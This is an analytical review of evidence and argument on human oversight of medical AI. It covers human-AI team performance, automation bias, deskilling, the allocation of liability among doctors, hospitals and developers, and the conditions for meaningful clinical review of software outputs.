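One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows that the skill of the person checking the AI matters as well as the software. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds, and participants saw its predictions in the same format for both tasks. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with AI, four points below the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, Emanuel's argument holds in many cases, but not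 all.

Most of these experiments tested older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures. As of October 2026, their analysis included 420 papers from all fields. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the smaller set of results that also covered AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

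Results from individual experiments varied widely around the averages. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is only one way to combine the two. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but warns that this comparison does not establish cause. A hospital that has software measure the spot in Mrs Dunn's lung and a doctor assess her history might do better than one that asks both for a diagnosis.

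Reviews limited to medicine are less one-sided. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. *From model failure to system harm* describes a 2026 meta-analysis of people working with language models. It found possible benefits, which depended on the task, but substantial uncertainty across outcomes.

### Doctors using language models

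Four trials tested doctors alone, doctors with a language model, and the model alone. Goh and colleagues tested 50 doctors on diagnosis in 2024 and 92 on managing patients in 2025, both times with GPT-4. McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave 20 internists difficult published cases and a Google model. Everett and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 clinicians to work with or without a version of GPT adapted for collaboration. The figures for the first three trials come from *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*.

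| Trial | What it scored | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning, six cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Right diagnosis among the top ten, 302 cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Management reasoning, five cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, 2026 | Diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |

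The AI alone scored highest every time, and the gap is widest in the 2024 trial, which supporters of autonomous AI often cite. That trial is weak evidence that doctors make good answers worse. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* explains, the researchers gave half the doctors access to the model alongside their usual resources. Those doctors chose what to ask it, so they may never have seen the answer that scored 92%, let alone overruled it.

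Everett and colleagues tested something closer to a real check. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first. The difference between either group and the AI alone could have been due to chance. In the 2025 management trial, doctors using the AI also scored almost the same as the AI alone. Doctors may therefore lose less of the AI's accuracy than the 2024 result suggests, though neither trial found that they added to it.

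AI assistance also helped in a more realistic setting. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* randomised doctors to work with or without an AI assistant during simulated consultations. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 65% of 120 consultations without AI and 75% of 140 with it. After statistical adjustment, the gain was 12.3 percentage points, but the plausible range was 2.7 to 22.6.

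Other studies compared AI with doctors but didn't test the two together. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur et al., 2026) used the records of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 model and attending physicians gave diagnoses at three stages, and two doctors judged the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model. At triage, when the least information was available, the model was right or very close in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for the physicians.

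Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang (*Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, 2026) that the result does not mean technology can replace doctors. The model worked from text, much of which clinicians had written after examining the patient. Emergency doctors also have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, which takes more than a correct diagnosis. But newer models have replaced o1, so the study probably understates what AI can now do with the same records.

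### Following wrong advice

Doctors can overrule the software too often (algorithm aversion) or follow it too readily (automation bias). Algorithm aversion raises *f*, the share of the software's right answers that doctors overrule, while automation bias lowers *c*, the share of its errors that they correct. Telling doctors to be more sceptical may therefore make them both catch more errors and reject more good advice.

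Researchers measure automation bias by deliberately showing clinicians wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that these suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

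| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column measures *c* directly, and the shortfall from 100% in the middle column measures *f*. Someone who copied every suggestion for those 40 mammograms would have been right 70% of the time. By the formula, the inexperienced radiologists would have scored about 62% and the very experienced ones about 71%, so only the very experienced group would have improved on the advice, and only slightly. If the software were right 95% of the time and *c* and *f* stayed the same, even that group would score about 80%, less than the software alone.

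That last figure is too pessimistic for most real tools. The radiologists had to pick one category on a scale, and some of their incorrect ratings may have been too close to the correct one to change a patient's care. They might also have followed the tool more closely if it had been proven. The fall in the right-hand column is harder to dismiss because it is so large and occurred in every group.

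Experiments elsewhere in medicine found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their results overall, but about 7% of the time they gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI. Earlier research in other specialties had found rates of 6 to 11%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced participants relied less on the AI.

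Explanations give clinicians limited protection against AI errors. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when the AI advising them had a systematic bias. Adding explanations based on the images made no significant difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI. Even when a clinician checks the advice, then, a patient can be worse off than if the software had given none.

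Doctors catch many errors when they know the subject well and the errors are visible. In a randomised trial of AMIE, a Google medical model, cardiologists found that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up details. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that the cardiologists usually identified these hallucinations, and that those working with AMIE made fewer errors overall than those without it. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. The trial did not test AMIE alone, so it cannot show whether the cardiologists also rejected good advice.

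### Loss of skill

A reviewer's ability to catch errors may also decline with use of the tool. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. It looked only at colonoscopies that 19 highly experienced doctors performed without AI, 795 in the three months before the AI was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

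The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain part of the fall. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with and without AI, up from 795, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Three months is a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark a growth, a habit that might be easier to reverse.

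Emanuel and his co-authors treat deskilling as a reason to expect AI to come to outperform doctors. Deskilling also weakens the safety-net argument, because a doctor who has stopped practising a task will correct fewer errors in it. The trials so far have mostly tested doctors who learned their work without AI. Doctors who train with it from the start may be worse at checking it, though nobody yet knows by how much. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2026 estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill over the long term.

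Deskilling is also a problem for autonomous AI. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will still need skilled doctors for power cuts and cyberattacks. If software handles the ordinary cases, those doctors will need another way to stay in practice, and paying for it reduces the savings from automation.

### From simulated cases to patients

Most of these experiments used written cases or actors, and some put doctors at a disadvantage. In 159 simulated consultations, expert physicians rated AMIE's questioning about the patient's complaint favourably 97% of the time and the doctors' questioning 50% of the time, but the doctors had to use an unfamiliar text chat. In a Microsoft study of 56 difficult cases, an AI system solved about four times as many as doctors who were not allowed to consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

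Written cases also remove a kind of error that doctors might be good at catching. A reader commented on Prasad's post that somebody has already checked the facts in such a case, leaving the doctor nothing to correct. Real records contain mistakes. If Mrs Dunn's file wrongly records that surgeons removed part of her right lung, software may interpret the film as if they had, while a doctor who examines her will find no scar. A trial based on accurate summaries would not measure the doctor's ability to notice such mistakes.

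Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that AI can collect the facts itself. Wachter had cited a study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described a case to it than when it received a written one. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were relaying somebody else's symptoms. One participant turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a "bad headache", which a real sufferer would be unlikely to do. The criticism is fair, but it does not fully answer Wachter, who thinks patients often don't know which of their symptoms matter.

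Their best evidence from practice is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient by chat and recommended treatment, then a doctor who could view its recommendations saw the patient. Judges rated the AI's recommendations above the doctors'. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the visits were for simple complaints in virtual urgent care, that the AI gave no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low, and that the judges knew which recommendations came from the AI. The doctors also may not have read the AI's recommendations, so the study doesn't establish that they considered its advice and made it worse.

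Decisions that look better in the records do not always make patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician warns against confusing the process of care with its outcome. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model that advised clinicians improved how they documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure. If the trial had measured only the records, it would have looked like a success. Many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, however, which makes a benefit to patients hard to detect.

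The evidence is stronger in medical imaging. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol (2026) describes more accurate reading of images as AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, and one that randomised trials have validated. But he has also commented that the case for AI outperforming doctors "remains unproven" because the studies were not based on real-world medicine.

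The largest recent example is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, AI estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could have been due to chance.

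In this trial a system with fewer human checks found more cancers, so the number of people who look at a film is a poor measure of safety. But a radiologist still read every film, and the trial had no group in which AI worked alone. The trial therefore supports replacing the second reader for most women, but not the first. Emanuel accepts that too few studies have compared AI with doctors in real care. He blames the lack of arrangements for regulating AI, paying for it and deciding who is liable for its errors.

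## Responsibility: who answers for the decision

Even if software made better decisions alone than with a doctor checking it, some patients would still be harmed, and somebody would have to answer for that. Software can't answer for it, because it has no money to pay compensation and no licence to lose. Many doctors therefore conclude that a clinician must keep making the decision, however accurate the software becomes.

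Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard defended this view in Annals of Internal Medicine in October 2026. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosis from written cases and records. But they think choosing tests and treatment is different, because somebody has to judge which risks are worth running for the patient. Guidelines rest on trials, but real patients often have several illnesses at once, or goals the trials did not measure. Good doctors therefore often depart from the technically correct answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

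Parsons and Rodman think the clinician should answer for the decision, partly because people who must answer for a result weigh the options differently from a system with nothing to lose. A doctor who expects to see the patient again will also consider which choices would preserve their relationship if things go badly. They add the condition that the clinician must still reason about the decision and have a stake in its outcome. A doctor who approves 40 CT orders in a row without opening the films would not meet this condition.

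### Blame, discipline and compensation

Suppose the software had given Mrs Dunn's film a low score, a radiologist had signed it off as normal, and the cancer had been found a year later, when surgery could no longer cure it. The radiologist might have to answer for this morally, professionally or legally, but being responsible in one of these ways doesn't always mean being responsible in the others.

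The radiologist's moral responsibility depends on what she could have known and done. She deserves blame if the spot was obvious and she barely looked, but not if hardly any radiologist would have seen it. Even then, she may owe Mrs Dunn an explanation. The developers may deserve some blame if they knew that the model missed this kind of tumour. The managers who chose the threshold may also deserve some.

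Professional discipline is meant mainly to protect future patients. A medical board can order a doctor to retrain or take away her licence, but it has no such power over a software company. It is also unlikely to gain that power by licensing the software, which the AMA opposes in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*. Boards may therefore concentrate on the doctor. When the Federation of State Medical Boards issued principles on AI, the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld complained to Law360 that the principles made physicians solely liable for harm. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen was surprised by the emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly.

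Legal liability mostly determines who pays, and the payer need not be at fault. In many countries a hospital must compensate patients for the negligence of a doctor it employs, even if its managers did nothing wrong. In New Zealand, a public scheme pays for injuries caused by treatment, largely regardless of fault, and the patient generally cannot sue for compensation as well.

### Whether the person who answers must also decide

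The argument for keeping a clinician also depends on the premise that whoever answers for a decision must have made it. This is false for legal liability. Hospital laboratories already release many routine blood results automatically when the values fall within set limits, and the laboratory still answers for a wrong result. A hospital that lets software file low-scoring X-rays as normal could likewise accept liability for every cancer the software misses, and could appoint a senior doctor to explain each one to the patient.

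Parsons and Rodman could reply that paying for harm is different from taking responsibility for a decision. A large company can treat compensation as a cost of doing business, and Mrs Dunn may want to hear from somebody who thought about her in particular. This reply works well when the decision was whether to operate, because the reasons for it concern her life and what she wanted. It is less persuasive for the X-ray. If software missed the spot, the useful explanation is about the model or the threshold, and a radiologist who wasn't involved with either can't give it.

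So the argument supports having a clinician make some treatment decisions, which is roughly where Parsons and Rodman apply it. It doesn't establish that a clinician must approve every step.

### The moral crumple zone

Keeping a clinician in charge can also make it harder to hold the right people responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. In her account, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, though automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

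*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes how a clinic could buy software that outperforms doctors and ask its doctors only to review the output. Because reviewing takes less time than a full assessment, the clinic could also give them more patients. The doctors end up accepting whatever the software suggests, but they remain formally in charge, so they may bear a larger share of the liability than their part in the decision warrants. That can shield the manufacturer and the clinic, which designed the workflow, from liability.

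Suppose the software is wrong about 50 of every 1,000 patients. A radiologist with enough time corrects 20 of these errors and signs off on the other 30. If the hospital doubles her workload and she corrects only five of every 50, she signs off on 45. She is then responsible on paper for more errors because she is less able to prevent them.

A court case in Alabama suggests that companies can benefit from giving doctors the final decision. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death claim involving a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That may be fair if the doctors could have spotted the error, but if they couldn't, the clause protected the developer without making the patient any safer.

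None of this means the clinician should be removed from the decision. One could instead give her more time, or make the hospital and the developer liable for errors she had no realistic chance of catching.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Most claims against doctors are for negligence. The patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the doctor's conduct fell below the accepted standard, and that this caused her injury. As Giorgetti and colleagues explain, courts usually rely on experts to say what the standard was. A bad result is not enough to prove negligence, and neither is the fact that the doctor followed software that turned out to be wrong.

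Suppose software recommends a dose of a cancer drug, and the dose the patient receives harms her. The table shows the likely result under the traditional rule, assuming there is one generally accepted dose.

| Software's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | Was the doctor negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, wrong for this patient | Follows it | Usual | Probably not |
| Unusual dose, wrong for this patient | Follows it | Unusual | Probably |
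| Usual dose, right for this patient | Rejects it | Unusual | Probably |
| Unusual dose, right for this patient | Rejects it | Usual | Probably not |

A doctor's legal responsibility depends on whether the treatment, such as a drug dose, was standard, not on whether the software was right. A doctor who rejects a better but unusual recommendation is fairly safe, while one who accepts it takes a legal risk if anything goes wrong. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes legal scholars who concluded that the safest use of medical AI is therefore to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway. They saw this as a problem because the cases where a better AI disagrees with doctors are the ones where it could improve care.

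When a doctor interprets an image, the standard is what a competent colleague would have seen and done, since there is no usual dose to compare with. For Mrs Dunn's missed cancer, experts would look at the film and say whether a competent radiologist would have noticed the spot. If so, the software's having missed it too would be a poor defence.

BMJ Future Health (2026) gives an example of the opposite problem. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag and it is wrong, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable for the delayed diagnosis if the nodule is cancer. In principle, she should win a lawsuit if other competent endocrinologists would also have called it a cyst, but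 the patient's lawyer can show the court that she overrode a warning.

The standard of care can also change. Once most competent doctors use a tool, failing to use it may become negligent. A clinician writing on KevinMD (2026) argues that prudent practice for a psychiatrist in 2026 increasingly includes overseeing the AI in her work. Courts have decided few cases on this, so the table is a prediction from general principles.

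### Experiments with mock jurors

In the United States, juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent, and they may not follow the traditional rule closely. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended a usual or unusual dose and a doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every story. When the AI recommended the usual dose, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, participants did not show a similar preference for doctors who rejected the advice and gave the usual one. Accepting unusual advice may therefore be less risky in front of a jury than the legal scholars feared.

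In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues had more than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The information about AI varied between descriptions. The table shows the share of participants who thought the radiologist had failed in her duty of care, and so sided with the patient.

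| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it, but the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist got little or no protection when the AI had made the same mistake, as the differences between the first two rows could have been due to chance. Disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right clearly hurt her. But when participants in the brain-bleed group also read that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, the 73% fell to about 49%. The effect was much smaller for lung cancer. A hospital that keeps good records of its software's false alarms might therefore be able to protect a radiologist who was right to be sceptical.

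Participants read a short description alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the evidence. Most claims also end before a trial. But lawyers consider what a jury would probably do when deciding whether to settle, so these attitudes can affect doctors who never go to court.

The results also complicate Parsons and Rodman's claim that having something to lose makes clinicians decide better. Being answerable may make a radiologist look at the film more carefully, but it may also lead her to order a CT scan she considers pointless, because she doesn't want to explain to a jury why she ignored the AI's flag. Doctors call this defensive medicine. It would weaken one of the main benefits of human review, a doctor's ability to dismiss the software's false alarms. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a similar problem from a 2025 paper in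 JAMA Health Forum. Doctors are expected to rely on tools without seeing how they work, while remaining fully accountable for the result, and the paper warns that the strain could cause burnout and further errors.

### The AMA's proposals

On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility between physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. According to Healthcare Dive's *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026), the AMA reasons that much of the development and deployment of AI is outside physicians' control, so they shouldn't be expected to stop the software from harming patients. Its general principle is that whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or limit the harm should be accountable.

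This resembles an older idea in legal theory, the "cheapest cost avoider", which the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Under this principle, the party that could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost, because that party then has a reason to avoid it. In Mrs Dunn's case, the developer would pay if the model was badly trained for films like hers, the hospital if it set the threshold too high, and the radiologist if she missed something any colleague would have seen. The principle is harder to apply when all three could have prevented the harm, which may be the usual situation.

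Contracts can undo such a division. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. These clauses may require a hospital or practice to cover the vendor's losses from a lawsuit, even if the software was at fault. The KevinMD writer says that "assume nothing, disclaim everything" was acceptable for software that booked appointments, but not for software that writes a suicide risk assessment.

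In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that it also wants AI companies to be required to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA says that a hospital or insurer that requires doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for the resulting errors, along with the vendor. One of its examples is a plausible recommendation based on an outdated diagnosis or incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may be unable to check.

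The AMA has an obvious interest in this, and its position on liability is in some tension with its separate framework on the physician's role, which says that patients will continue to rely on physicians for accountability that technology alone cannot provide. If accountability is the reason for keeping a doctor in the loop, a law that protects the doctor from liability weakens that reason. The two positions are compatible if doctors answer for their own judgment and companies answer for their products. But those responsibilities are often hard to separate, for instance when a doctor uses the software as intended and fails to notice an odd result.

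Other parties would prefer that someone else be liable. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how their systems perform, while AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, who said that hospitals and leading AI companies are in a "standoff" over who will control AI agents and answer for them. In most US states, he said, the healthcare provider is still the liable party. He thinks this may begin to change. Doctronic, whose AI helps renew prescriptions in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, which he sees as a possible sign of that change.

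Patients may lose out while the other parties blame one another. Cohen told Medical Brief that a patient might struggle to get information about how an AI product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the AI caused the harm. His co-author Michelle Mello, of Stanford, thinks courts are well equipped to resolve the legal questions.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has made it easier to sue the maker of an AI system. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers must compensate people injured by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that did not mention software, although a substantial modification can bring them under the new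 rules.

The directive deals with several of the obstacles Cohen describes. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. Its liability is not reduced because somebody else contributed to the harm, so a radiologist's failure to catch the error would not reduce what the manufacturer owed Mrs Dunn. An argument like the one that succeeded in Alabama would therefore be much weaker in the EU.

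Mrs Dunn's claim would still depend on the software being defective, and a wrong answer doesn't necessarily make it so. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the manufacturer says that its software misses one cancer in 20, and that is accurate, it can argue that hers was one of those misses. She would have a better case if the software missed far more cancers than that on the type of machine her hospital uses, and the manufacturer had not warned about it.

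Each member state has to pass its own law to carry out the directive, also by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, a patient generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, so anyone with a claim needs to check the national law. National laws will also differ. For example, manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but countries may remove this defence for some products. National law still governs negligence claims against the hospital or the radiologist. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

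## Meaningful control: what a reviewer needs

A hospital can require a doctor to sign off every output of its software without giving her a real chance of catching a mistake. Meaningful control is oversight by someone with the knowledge, time, authority and practical means to change the outcome. Formal sign-off requires only that somebody approve the output. Either way, the patient's record shows a name and a time beside the result. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* points out that a nominal checkpoint can satisfy the procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

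Patients probably expect a doctor to do more than sign off on an AI's output. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered a doctor's oversight necessary when AI assists with endoscopy.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" became common in debates about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) gives it a general definition with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for what it does.

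Suppose Mr Hale has had the lung surgery he chose. Two nights later, at 3 a.m., software that reads his vital signs and blood results raises an alert for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and can kill quickly. The hospital uses the software so that infected patients get antibiotics early. But heart rate and white cell count often rise after a major operation without any infection. If the software is reacting to the operation, it fails the tracking condition, because it isn't responding to infection, which is the hospital's reason for using it. The tracing condition fails if the doctor on call doesn't know how the alert works and the committee that bought the software assumed she would catch its errors.

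Neither condition requires a person to approve each output, so software that acts alone could meet both. Software could also fail both even if a doctor signs every output. The two conditions are useful for judging whether a hospital as a whole controls its software, but they give little guidance on what a doctor on a night shift needs to review an output.

### A sepsis alert at night

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen proposed more practical conditions in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene.

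A reviewer needs to know how often the alerts are right. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) examines the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used American product, as one of several cases where responsibility for clinical AI was unclear. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Only 12% of the stays that triggered an alert involved sepsis, and the model missed 67% of the patients who had it. A doctor who knows the first figure will treat an alert as a reason to examine Mr Hale, not as a diagnosis. If she also knows the second, she won't be reassured when there is no alert. Epic has since revised the model, so she would need the figures for her hospital's version, preferably for patients who have just had surgery. Few doctors have such figures. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (van Voorst) drew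 on discussions with 121 clinicians and found that oversight gets worse when clinicians lack digital skills.

The doctor has less time at night. Examining Mr Hale and reading the surgeon's notes might take 20 minutes, while accepting the alert takes a few seconds. If 12% of alerts are right, the doctor has to make these checks about eight times to find one case of sepsis, which takes nearly three hours.

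Once the doctor decides that Mr Hale has no infection, she needs the authority to act on that judgement. Suppose the hospital's protocol requires antibiotics and a large volume of fluid through a drip after every alert. The fluid could harm Mr Hale because he is missing part of a lung, and it can collect in his lungs. The doctor must be free to depart from the protocol, but a junior doctor may not feel free to do so without waking a senior colleague. The bedside nurse may have the least say in the decision, despite perhaps knowing the patient best.

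Thai and Lum (2026), in *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm*, found a similar problem at Singapore General Hospital. They interviewed 27 nurses and clinicians about software that predicts death and long intensive care stays after surgery. The staff had no clear instructions for acting on a score, and they felt little ownership of the tool because of professional hierarchy and vague roles. They had come to use it more to follow procedure than to care for patients.

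Finally, the doctor has to be able to act on her decision. Her authority to cancel the fluid is little use if the drip is already running when she arrives. She also needs a laboratory that can run a blood test at night and somebody to call if the software seems broken. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors or uncertainty. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians must be able to carry on safely when the system is unavailable. If the nurses stopped doing their own sepsis checks when the software arrived, the doctor can no longer safely ignore it.

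Each condition is a matter of degree, so a hospital can always claim to have met it to some extent. It could apply a stricter test by measuring whether reviewers change wrong outputs in practice.

### Sixty outputs in a shift

Suppose a doctor must review 60 outputs in a shift and spends two minutes on each, or two hours in total. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, she can expect an average of 0.6 errors per shift. In about 55% of shifts (0.99^60), there will be no errors for her to find in those two hours.

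| Software's error rate | Shifts with no error to catch | Review time for each error present |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40 minutes |
| 1% | 55% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 0.1% | 94% | 33 hours 20 minutes |

She also won't catch every error. If she catches 40% of them, as in the earlier example, and the error rate is 1%, she spends more than eight hours reviewing for each error she corrects. That may be worthwhile if the correction saves a life, but it takes those hours away from the care of other patients.

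Reviewers are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same images as a separate set, in which half showed cancer, they missed 12%. If the same holds for software's errors, a reviewer will catch a smaller share of them as the software improves, even if she tries just as hard.

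These figures assume that errors occur independently. A faulty update could produce dozens of errors in one night. The doctor might notice the problem, but correcting the outputs one at a time would be a poor way to deal with it.

### Critiques of routine review

The thyroid nodule case above comes from *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026). US, EU and WHO authorities all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this makes clinicians the final guarantors of safety, on the fragile assumption that they can reliably catch the errors of complex software while caring for patients. The tools also differ greatly. Hospitals often develop their own emergency department risk scores without regulation, while regulators treat radiology software as a medical device.

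Their main complaint is that responsibility for safety is shifting from developers to doctors, which suggests that developers and institutions should take more of it back. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, which also says that having a clinician in the loop is not a panacea, proposes ways to do this. Hospitals would set up multidisciplinary governance committees and audit algorithms continually, and developers would involve users in the design so that outputs are easier to verify. These measures would probably reduce the number of bad alerts that reach doctors, who would still have to deal with the rest.

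Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues make a more political argument in *Who's really in the loop?*, a June 2026 Lancet article that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarised for the health information network HIFA. They argue that review fails because AI can spread existing inequalities on an unprecedented scale, because a single supposedly neutral reviewer can miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and because clinicians lack the conditions they need to question what the software produces. They add that in many poorer countries, where clinicians have very many patients, constant human review is unrealistic and may even increase the risk.

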